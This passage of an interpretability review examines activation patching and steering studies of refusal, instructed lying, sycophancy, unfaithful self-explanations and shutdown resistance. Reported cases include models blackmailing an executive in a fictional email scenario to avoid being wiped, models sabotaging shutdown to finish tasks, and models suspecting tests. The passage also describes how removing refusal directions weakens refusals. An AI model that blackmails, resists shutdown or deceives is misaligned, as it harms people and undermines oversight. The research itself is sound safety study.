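Liu and Chen also found that DAS is good at locating hidden pathways. When they trained it on models with visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mainly on those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. Nothing in the search favors the model's usual mechanism over an easier route to the expected answer.

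Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On the gender task, it reduced the share of DAS successes that depended on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does, so Liu and Chen ran the later-layer test on unmodified models. They counted the successes in which unusual activity supplied more than a typical margin between the two answers. They found none for whole-activation patches. For mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in any model and task.

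They also tried restricted DAS, which excludes from the search the directions that vary most and the direction that ordinary DAS found. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one high-variance direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes depended on unusual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement depended on it (49 of 154 with one high-variance direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on IOI there were none.

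Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they can't confirm which mechanism the model normally uses. The zeros are also inconclusive, because the count can miss pathways. In models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

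### Choosing a replacement

These experiments favour closely matched pairs, though less decisively than the results of zero suggest. Liu and Chen's whole-activation patches replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer, using prompts that differed in one variable. Liu and Chen didn't patch single heads or test distant prompts, noise, zero ablation or mean ablation, so the case against those replacements has to rest mostly on how they work.

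Noise pushes the model furthest from its normal states, because it gives tokens embeddings that no real token has. The whole counterfactual run is therefore unnatural before any patching, and restoring one natural activation doesn't make the rest of it natural. This fits the disturbed attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda saw.

Zero may be an ordinary value for a neuron that is usually off, but far outside the natural range for an attention head whose output is never close to zero. A researcher can check this by comparing zero with the component's recorded activations, but can't tell from the distance between them whether a large effect came from the wrong mechanism.

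A mean may be a value that no input produces, as Redwood Research objected, but replacing activations with their mean gives some protection that replacing them with zeros doesn't. Suppose a later unit switches on only when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If none of the averaged prompts reaches the threshold, their average can't reach it either. This holds only if all of the unit's inputs are replaced with their averages. When a researcher replaces one head with its mean, the other heads keep their original values, so the protection is incomplete.

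Optimised constants are more suspect than ordinary means because the search for them, like DAS, optimises for a good output regardless of how the model produces it. Nobody has shown that these constants activate hidden pathways, but the results for DAS are a reason to check.

Some experiments still need zeros, means or distant prompts, because matched pairs hide whatever the two prompts share. The later-layer test could be adapted to those experiments. If the damage from zeroing a head largely disappears when later neurons are kept within their natural ranges, the damage probably came more from the unnatural zero than from losing the information the head carries.

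## Refusal: what harmful and harmless prompts isolate

Researchers usually study refusal by comparing a request the model refuses, such as how to make a bomb, with one it answers, such as how to make a cake. The two requests differ in topic, in wording, in how harmful the model represents them as being, and in whether the model refuses. If copying a component's activation from one prompt to the other changes the reply, the component could carry information about any of these differences. Even a component that only detects that a prompt is about explosives would have this effect if refusal depends on later layers using that information.

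### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get a direction in activation space. Removing this direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

A later study that follows this procedure, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), uses 128 harmful requests from four safety datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The researchers did not match the two groups for topic or wording, so the difference between the groups' averages mixes all four variables. They then chose among candidate directions by testing how each one affected refusal. This favours a direction that controls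 refusal, but a direction that represents harmfulness could also control it if the model refuses whatever it represents as harmful.

Removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero. This is a form of zero ablation, so it is neutral only if zero is a neutral value for that component.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, which researchers had often assumed represented both. They steered models by adding each direction to the activations. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to represent harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how harmful the model represented the request to be. They also found that a model may refuse an instruction that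 it internally represents as harmless.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its harmfulness direction comes from "request twins", pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The direction separated the two kinds by about five standard deviations, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.16 (1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles). The researchers measured harmfulness at a token in the instruction and refusal at the later token where the reply is determined, so some of the difference may come from the change of position. The steering results don't depend on that comparison, so they are probably better evidence. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions, and trains models to couple them to make jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal,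 less effective.

Another way to separate the variables is to compare refusals with answers among prompts that are all somewhat harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) starts from 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generates five chains of reasoning for each prompt, then five replies from each chain. One contrast compares prompts the model refused at least 80% of the time with prompts it answered at least 80% of the time, though the answered prompts may still be milder on average. A finer contrast compares chains of reasoning that led to five refusals with chains that led to five answers, so the same prompt can appear on both sides.

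### Four studies, four contrasts

Four patching studies each use a different contrast. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses the standard harmful and harmless pairs to study how different kinds of training change refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) scrambles the letters of safety-related words. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process both images and text, and replaces activations with their average over safe requests. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compares statements with the same propositions phrased as questions.

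| Study | Models | Contrast | Replacement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, each trained in three ways | 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts | Harmless values in the harmful run | Effects peak in late layers; leading components vary with training method and model |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (main experiment) | 16 harmful prompts, with and without scrambled keywords | Zero, for 50 neurons | Response format changes on 80% of 520 prompts; 3 replies count as harmful compliance |
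| Li and colleagues | Ten vision-language models | 900 harmful and 900 safe text requests; separately, harmful and safe images with one fixed request | Mean over safe requests, one neuron at a time | 48 to 130 safety neurons for text, 0 to 9 for images |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 108 sets: a statement, a question, and the question followed by "Yes" | The other version's values, at 1 to 22 positions | Refusal rates of 29.6%, 8.3% and 19.4%; the patching result depends on the positions |

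### The standard pairs after different training

Nguyen and colleagues trained each base model in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good replies, SFT with added written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They then patched activations from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one and measured how far the logits moved towards those of the harmless prompt.

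The residual stream had its largest effects in late layers in all three models. This is weak evidence about where the model computes the decision to refuse, because a late residual stream may already contain that decision. Xu and colleagues similarly note that, in their own experiment, patching the last layer closes the whole gap in the first token simply because that layer determines the logits.

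All but one of the trained models also showed positive effects at the first layer. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned concepts of harm before safety training. But at the first layer the residual stream holds little more than the words of the prompt, so patching there may just replace harmful wording with harmless wording. The standard pairs can't distinguish these explanations, because the wording and the harmfulness change together in each pair.

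The differences between training methods are more informative, because the prompts stay the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head had the dominant effect after SFT (a score of −0.33), while an MLP layer had it after training with reasoning (+0.90). After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, MLP layers dominated under all three methods.

Even so, the same prompts don't give every model the same contrast. Gemma-2-9B trained with ORPO refused 31.6% of harmless prompts designed to look alarming. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the 256 harmless prompts from the pairs, it refused 18 prompts in one run that it answered in the other. If a model refuses both prompts in a pair, the prompts still differ in topic and harmfulness, but not in whether the model refuses them. The logit differences for the two prompts may then be close together, which makes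 the score unstable.

### Changing how a refusal begins

Liu and colleagues changed "methamphetamine" to "metahmphetamine", for example, which a person can still read but which the model splits into different tokens. They ranked each MLP neuron by

importance = c × Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation when the word is scrambled, and c is how strongly the neuron's output weights push towards refusal tokens such as "Sorry" and away from tokens such as "Sure". The 50 highest-ranked neurons, out of 350,208, were in the last seven of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers.

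Zeroing these neurons reduced the logit gap between refusal and compliance tokens by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. Setting them to their values on harmful prompts made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. On 520 harmful AdvBench prompts, though, zeroing them mostly changed the kind of refusal. In 296 cases, the model replaced "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Only three replies counted as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers.

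Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. This fits most of the replies, although another 96 were unclear, and some of those began as a story or an article before changing course. The metric probably explains much of the result, because it scores only the first token of the reply and so favours neurons that influence the opening words.

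The same paper reports that zeroing the 50 neurons changed 12 of 14 refusals "to compliance" on the prompts used to find them, which seems to conflict with 3 out of 520. The most likely explanation is that the smaller test counted any reply without a standard refusal as compliance, while the larger one had a separate category for warnings.

Li and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring refusals in two ways, with a list of standard phrases and with GPT-4o as a judge. They replaced the activations of each model's text safety neurons, then divided the drop in refusals measured by GPT-4o by the drop measured with the phrase list. A ratio near 0 means the neurons mainly affected phrasing. Across the ten models, the ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 on one set of harmful prompts. In Gemma-4-31B it was 0.97 on that set and 0.09 on another, so the same neurons can seem to control the decision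 to refuse or just the phrasing, depending on the test prompts.

Both studies found that a component can change the words of a refusal without changing the decision. Their neuron counts are not comparable because they used different selection methods. Liu and colleagues chose to keep 50 neurons, though the effect levelled off at around 37. Li and colleagues kept every neuron that passed a statistical test against 300 control neurons, and repeated the search twice to find backups.

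### Safe averages and safe images

Li and colleagues replaced activations with their mean across safe requests rather than with zero, because setting them to zero might put the model into an unnatural state. They say the mean simulates what would happen "if the input had appeared safe", so it is closer to a swap than to a deletion. On the dose scale introduced earlier, a neuron that distinguishes harmful from safe requests gets about −1 on average, as it would from a swap. Using the mean across both kinds of request would put it closer to 0 on that scale.

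They didn't directly compare the safe mean with zero. They found that replacing a single neuron's activation barely changed the length of the residual stream, but zeroing one might also barely change it.

They first trained a classifier to separate harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered. They discarded all other cases, and argue that this makes the classifier detect active safety behaviour rather than harmful content. But in the remaining cases the model refused all the harmful requests and only those, so the classifier could use either harmfulness or refusal. The discarded cases, such as harmful requests that the model answered, could have distinguished the two. The later patching test shows that the chosen neurons affect refusal, but they could do so by carrying information about harm.

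The comparison of text with images has a similar problem. The harmful and safe text requests came from different datasets and differed in topic and wording, while the images all came with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. A search could find fewer neurons for images partly because the harmful and safe inputs differed less.

This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Replacing the activations of the text neurons reduced refusals by 2 to 21 percentage points on requests from a new dataset, while the image neurons had little consistent effect outside the images used to find them. In Gemma-4-31B, the search found no image neurons even though the model refused more than 90% of the time on the images used for the search. (The zero for GLM-4.1V means much less, because that model refused only 5.7% of the time.)

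Li and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that separates the variables better. They combined eight image conditions with three kinds of text request, so they could change the image while keeping the request the same. When the request was harmful, the image usually made little difference. With a harmless request and a harmful image, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

### A statement and a question

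Xu and colleagues keep the topic and nearly all the wording constant. Each statement expresses a harmful proposition, such as a stereotype. Rephrasing it as a question removes the endorsement, and adding "Yes" restores it. Refusal fell from 29.6% for statements to 8.3% for questions, then rose only to 19.4% when "Yes" was added.

To choose a layer for their main experiments, they took seven separate cases where the model refused the statement but not the question. They copied the question's residual stream into the run on the statement at layers 51 to 55 of 64. Copying it only at the punctuation mark stopped none of the refusals, and copying it only at the final position stopped four, or five at layer 55. Copying all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end stopped all seven at every layer tested.

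The result for all 22 positions is nearly guaranteed. If the two prompts are identical before the punctuation mark, their activations there are identical too. Copying the activations from the punctuation mark onward therefore replaces every difference between the two residual streams at that layer, so at least the first token of the reply should match the reply to the question.

The zero for the punctuation mark is also easy to misread. The mark matters because it turns the statement into a question, but by layer 51 its influence has probably moved to later positions. Nanda saw the same kind of movement in the IOI task. Depending on which positions they patched, Xu and colleagues could have concluded that layer 52 accounted for none of the effect (the punctuation mark), a little over half of it (the final position), or all of it (all 22 positions).

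The researchers also examined the mechanism in 13 cases where the model refused the statement but neither the question nor the question with "Yes". Patching the statement's activations into the "Yes" version at the last 21 positions restored refusal in 12 of them. The researchers then separated the activation difference between the statement and the "Yes" version into a part along the change from statement to question and a remainder. The first part restored refusal in 11 cases, and the remainder in none.

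They also built a refusal direction by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't, using separate statements and questions. When they removed this direction from the first part, the number of restored refusals fell from 11 to 1. In 105 further sets, adding "Yes" reversed 63% of the question's effect along this direction. The model therefore seems to recover the endorsement without fully recovering the internal state that leads to refusal. This evidence is stronger than a result from the standard pairs would be, because a change of topic can't explain it, but it comes from one model and 13 cases chosen for their behaviour.

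### Do the studies agree on where refusal happens?

Three of the studies find their main effects in late layers, partly because of how they measure them. Nguyen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both patch the residual stream, which may already contain the decision by the late layers. Liu and colleagues score neurons by their direct effect on the output, which favours neurons near the end. Li and colleagues measure each neuron's total effect on the first token, including its effects through later layers, and find their text neurons mostly in the middle layers. These results could all be true of the same model.

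### Changing the contrast in one model

The broadest comparison of contrasts within a single model uses steering. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 refusal directions in each of three models. Some came from harmful requests, others from incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Ten of the 11 contrasts used the same pool of harmless prompts, so they differed only in the prompts compared against it.

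In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet at the strengths reported, adding any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, adding a direction derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

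Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions work like one control knob. Refusal rates this close to 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, although the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. There are also exceptions, such as the direction from incomplete questions in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started.

*Removing* the directions gave much less uniform results. In Qwen, it eliminated between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the contrast used to find the direction. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds of prompt had a large effect in all three models, which suggests that the contrasts share a common component of refusal, but that most of them capture it poorly on their own.

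The closest test for individual neurons is in an appendix to *Perturbation Probing*. Liu and colleagues compared scrambling keywords with deleting them and with using prompts on a matched topic. Any two of these contrasts shared 31 to 36 of their top 50 neurons, while two random halves of the prompts shared 47, so the choice of contrast matters more than the sample of prompts. General harmful prompts and prompts about suicide shared 33 of 50 (66%), about as many as two different contrasts. Replacing the refusal token in the metric with an entirely different token left an overlap of only 30%.

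Part of the overlap between contrasts also comes from the importance score itself. Its factor c depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same under every contrast, and neurons with a large c have an advantage each time. The appendix compares the lists of neurons but not the effects of zeroing them, so it can't show whether zeroing the neurons found by deleting keywords also changes only the form of a refusal.

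*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a more limited test, which uses an internal score based on harmful and benign reference pairs. Requests that models still refused inside a roleplay scored higher than ones they stopped refusing, and this remained true when the researchers built the reference from a separate set of pairs. This shows that the result doesn't depend on particular prompts. But the new pairs were of the same kind as the old ones, so the test doesn't show whether the result would hold with a different contrast.

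None of these studies compares the effects of patching the same components of one model with standard pairs, scrambled keywords, and statements changed to questions. A head that matters for the standard pairs but not for the statement-to-question pairs might represent the prompt's topic or harmfulness. A head that matters for both would be a better candidate for the refusal decision.

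## Deception, sycophancy, test awareness and self-explanation

To study lying, researchers need a model that lies, and the easiest way to get one is to instruct it to lie. The experiment then compares different instructions as well as lying and honesty. Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), test awareness and models' explanations of their own answers raise similar problems, because no one-word change to a prompt can produce them without also changing something else.

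### Instructed lying and honesty

The two inputs in the usual pair contain the same true statement, but one begins with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. In the version that Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examine in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model must pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person". The researchers supply the reply themselves and ignore its last five tokens, so the part they record ("The blue whale is the...") could still end truthfully or falsely. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design and notes that only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, differs within a pair.

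The two prompts are worded very similarly, but the instruction changes both the role the model has to play and its reason to say something false. The pair also can't represent an unprompted lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that earlier patching studies of lying used explicitly prompted lies.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how far "the instruction was deceptive" can stand in for "the model lied". If both instructions appear equally often, the two labels agree at a rate of

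½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of trials on which the model lies under that instruction. A model that lies on 5% of trials when told to be honest and on 60% when told to deceive gives ½(0.95 + 0.60), or 77.5%. With perfect obedience the labels coincide, and the data can't distinguish a component that carries the instruction from one that carries the lie.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) looked for the attention heads behind instructed lying by replacing each head's activation in an honest run with its mean over lying runs. It used 20 lying prompts, with up to 100 examples each, which makes the result less dependent on one wording, though all 20 are instructions to lie. Averaging over many statements would also remove any information the head carried about the particular statement, so some of the change in output might have nothing to do with lying. Patching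 in the mean over honest runs would show how much of the change comes from this loss of information.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) used a control of this sort. To make deceptive sentences in a model's reasoning less likely, it patched selected attention heads with activations from honest runs, and compared the results with patches from other deceptive runs. In most models, the deceptive patches had a weak effect, between 1.1% and 21.1%. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, their effect reached 50.6% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 77.3% for the honest patches. Much of the effect in that model may therefore come from replacing the activations with those from another run, whether or not that run was honest.

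The best evidence on changing the instruction pair comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception elsewhere, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

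On one set of lies told under pressure, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than chance, while a pair written about lying under pressure gave 0.697. The researchers chose the second pair after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. In a fairer test, on synthetic examples of 16 known types of deception, the pair written for each type beat the default on 12 of the 16.

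Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that probes detect the intent to deceive, and that there are several kinds of intent. But in one of their examples, the default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, its output depends on the role at least as much as on whether the model is lying.

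These results come from reading activations, not replacing them. The corresponding patching experiment would take donor activations for the same heads from several instruction pairs and check whether they still changed the answer. A head that changed the answer only with the "pretend you are a deceptive person" donors would be a poor candidate for a general mechanism of lying.

### Agreeing with a user

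Studies of sycophancy commonly compare a question that includes a user's wrong opinion with the same question without an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in seven models. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference shifted towards the user's answer at around layer 19, and patching activations between the two prompts at such turning points could reduce the sycophancy.

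The added sentence also mentions a specific letter, so a head that copies recently mentioned letters, regardless of who holds the belief, could pass this patching test. Changing "I believe" to "They believe" consistently lowered agreement while keeping the letter and almost all the wording, so copying can't fully explain the agreement. Patching between these two versions would isolate deference to the user better than patching from the plain question does.

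Steering with a direction computed from agreement and disagreement can also reduce agreement with correct statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed such a direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from averages, like the refusal direction, and used it to steer the model towards disagreement. Buchan tested both sides of each topic, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". From similar starting rates (93.2% and 95.7%), agreement fell by 88.9% on items where the model had agreed with both sides and by 14.3% on correct factual statements. A test using only false statements would have missed the second drop.

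The direction is therefore partly a direction for saying no. The smaller drop on facts could mean that the direction affects sycophancy more, or only that the model's factual answers are harder to change. Buchan allows for something like the second explanation.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement. But before steering, the model correctly agreed with true claims only 6.2% of the time, so genuine agreement could not fall much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeated its steering test with the answer options in reverse order to separate sycophancy from a tendency to answer "Agree".

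### The same heads under four contrasts

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applied one analysis to four contrasts:

- Sycophancy: the user states a wrong answer to a trivia question, or the right one.
- Factual lying: a statement is false, or true.
- Instructed lying: the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood, or to be honest.
- Opinion: the model agrees or disagrees with a contested claim that has no correct answer.

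The first contrast is better matched than opinion against no opinion, because the user states a view in both prompts. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their average output differed between the two sides of each contrast, and checked the ranking against patching in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for the two kinds of lying; about one would overlap by chance.

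| Model | Heads in each list | Shared with factual lying | Shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Pandey concludes that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, and that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The large overlap in the third column is partly due to the choice of contrasts, because both pair a prompt containing a false claim with one containing a true claim. Any head that responds to falsehood should therefore rank highly in both lists. The overlap supports the claim that models register the error, but it is weaker evidence for a shared lying mechanism, because a model can process a false statement without lying.

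The overlap is smaller in six of the seven models for instructed lying, the only contrast in which the model has to say something false. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap is 6 heads out of 15, while a control task with no judgement of correctness shared 5. A researcher who had used only that model and that contrast might well have reported two mostly separate mechanisms. Pandey also patched individual connections and found that their effects correlated above 0.97 across the three contrasts, but this result covers only the 216 connections that all three circuits share.

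The opinion contrast picked out many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness (a cosine similarity below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and factual lying). The same head can evidently carry different information in different tasks, which is another way that overlap between lists of heads can mislead.

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% to 70%). So although these heads respond to false statements in both settings, they seem necessary only in the sycophancy setting. At 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads with their means no longer showed that they were necessary, although patching them in still restored the behaviour. This is the pattern expected from the OR circuit if larger models have more backups.

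### Does an explanation use the cause of the answer?

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a further computation, which may reuse whatever produced the answer or may construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a known cause to test which it does.

Each multiple-choice question began with the claim that a domain expert had concluded the answer was (X), which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt then asked why the model had chosen X, only 0.4% to 6.4% of the explanations credited the expert.

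The counterfactual prompt is identical except that the expert names a different wrong option, X′. The answer under discussion stays X in every condition, even on questions where the model would have chosen something else. An intervention can therefore change the explanation but not the decision.

Eftekharizadeh sets out a series of increasingly strong claims. Activations can contain information about the cue, a few components can account for most of an effect, and changing those components can change the output, even if the explanation does not depend on which option the cue named. Each stronger claim needs its own control that removes the identity of the cue and matches everything else as closely as possible.

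The first experiment searched for components that carried the cue's effect in the explanation run. The top components recovered 1.85 times as much of that effect as random components of the same type from the same layers, below the threshold of 2 set in advance.

In the second, Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that wrote the explanation. This moved the output by 0.194 when the donor's cue named X and by 0.189 when it named X′. With only the first donor, the result would have looked clearly positive, although nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run. A sham donor, whose cue named an option that didn't exist, produced an effect ten times as large.

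The third experiment fitted directions that predicted which option the cue named, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97. Removing the direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the output only 0.28% as far as changing the cue did. This effect was reliably larger than that of removing a random direction of similar geometry, a control many papers would accept as sufficient. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

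A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the preset criterion on one measure, when Eftekharizadeh replaced the signal along the cue direction instead of removing it. But that edit was roughly three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass but says the difference in size prevents a clear causal interpretation.

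The matched pair also has a confound, because the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain when naming X and contradicts it when naming X′. A component that responds only to disagreement would look the same as one that represents the option's name. Eftekharizadeh states that the design can't separate the two, and so claims to test only sensitivity to the whole contrast. Comparing X′ with another wrong option, X″, would change only the name and keep the disagreement constant, but it would need questions with at least three wrong options.

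The negative results are also narrow. The third experiment edited a single token position and left the expert's sentence in the prompt, where later positions could still attend to it directly. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", and doesn't claim that they ignore it.

### Editing the reasoning instead of the activations

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can edit that reasoning instead of patching activations, and let the model compute its own activations from the new text. The choice of replacement still matters, because a researcher may write a sentence that the model would never write at that point.

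*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies four reasoning models in a scenario where the model handles email at a fictional company. The model learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some runs end in blackmail, and the reasoning in those runs often includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival." The presence of such sentences doesn't by itself show that they drive the blackmail.

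To measure a sentence's effect, Macar and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their outcomes with those of runs that included the original. By this measure, all types of sentences had about the same effect. However, the removed idea often came back later in the text, so this method didn't fully remove it. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, self-preservation sentences had a negligible effect (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), and sentences that stated plans had a clearly larger one.

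The high score for planning partly follows from the method, because a model that never writes down a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to threaten him. The low score for self-preservation is more informative. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, typically disappearing after one to four attempts.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences, some written by hand or taken from other reasoning and some resampled from the model at that point. Sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas changed the rate of blackmail very little when they were handwritten or taken from other reasoning, but reduced it by up to 100% when they were resampled. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, whatever their source. The source of the text therefore changes how important doubt appears to be, while the apparent role of self-preservation depends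 on whether the researcher lets the idea return.

Macar and colleagues attribute the gap to models' tendency to ignore or overwrite sentences that don't fit. Their figures only partly support this. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones, but the share that changed the plan was nearly the same (64.7% and 67.4%).

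They compare another of their experiments to activation patching. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint about the answer, but that never mentioned the hint, and gave increasingly long portions of it to the same model without the hint. Over 40 questions, the hinted answer became steadily more likely as the portions grew. An unmentioned cause can thus influence the answer through the wording of the reasoning, which can't happen with an explanation written after the answer.

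None of this rules out a motive that never appears in the text. Macar and colleagues say so, and they call the self-preservation finding a null result.

### Shutdown resistance and suspected tests

Editing the prompt changed the explanation of another apparent case of self-preservation. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and varied the instructions. Partway through the task, the model receives a message that requesting the next problem will shut the machine down. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied, over 1,000 runs per condition.

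| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The instruction also says that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown, which comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% includes only runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem. The team counted the other 93% as non-compliance, but the model often tried to submit its answers early in those runs, so non-compliance doesn't necessarily mean sabotage.

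Without the clarified instruction, the behaviour could be mistaken for a drive to survive. The other conditions suggest that the model was trying to finish its task and didn't know which instruction took priority. Palisade's paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also says that models resist to complete the task. It covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, and finds that the models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always end it. The DeepMind team found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own.

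A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a model might still recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its goals but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The experiments can't rule this out. The team added the warning that the model would be wiped to only the clarified instruction, where compliance was already 100%, so a weak preference for survival could easily have gone unnoticed. Adding the warning to the instruction that produced 84% compliance would be a better test.

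All of these are edits to text, and a patching study that used them would have the same confounds. Patching between the 84% and 100% prompts should find components that process the priority of instructions, and those components may have nothing to do with self-preservation.

The DeepMind team also found signs that Gemini suspected it was being tested. In 89% of the *non-compliant* runs in the condition with 84% compliance, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the condition with no advance instruction, the figure was 33%. Showing that this suspicion contributed to the resistance would require at least knowing how often it appeared in compliant runs.

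Studies of test awareness usually contrast a prompt that looks like an evaluation with one that looks like ordinary use. These prompts also tend to differ in format, realism and stakes, so a direction computed from them might separate tidy puzzles from messy requests rather than tests from ordinary use. Telling the model that it is in a test allows the two prompts to match more closely in wording, but the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

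A more convincing experiment would keep the task the same and signal a test in several unrelated ways, such as an explicit label, implausible details, and a benchmark's answer format. Each signal would need a matched paraphrase as its baseline. The researcher would then patch the same components for every signal. If patching a component changed the model's behaviour every time, and changed it more than patching with the paraphrases did, that component would be a reasonable candidate for representing that the model is being tested.

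## What a patching result should report

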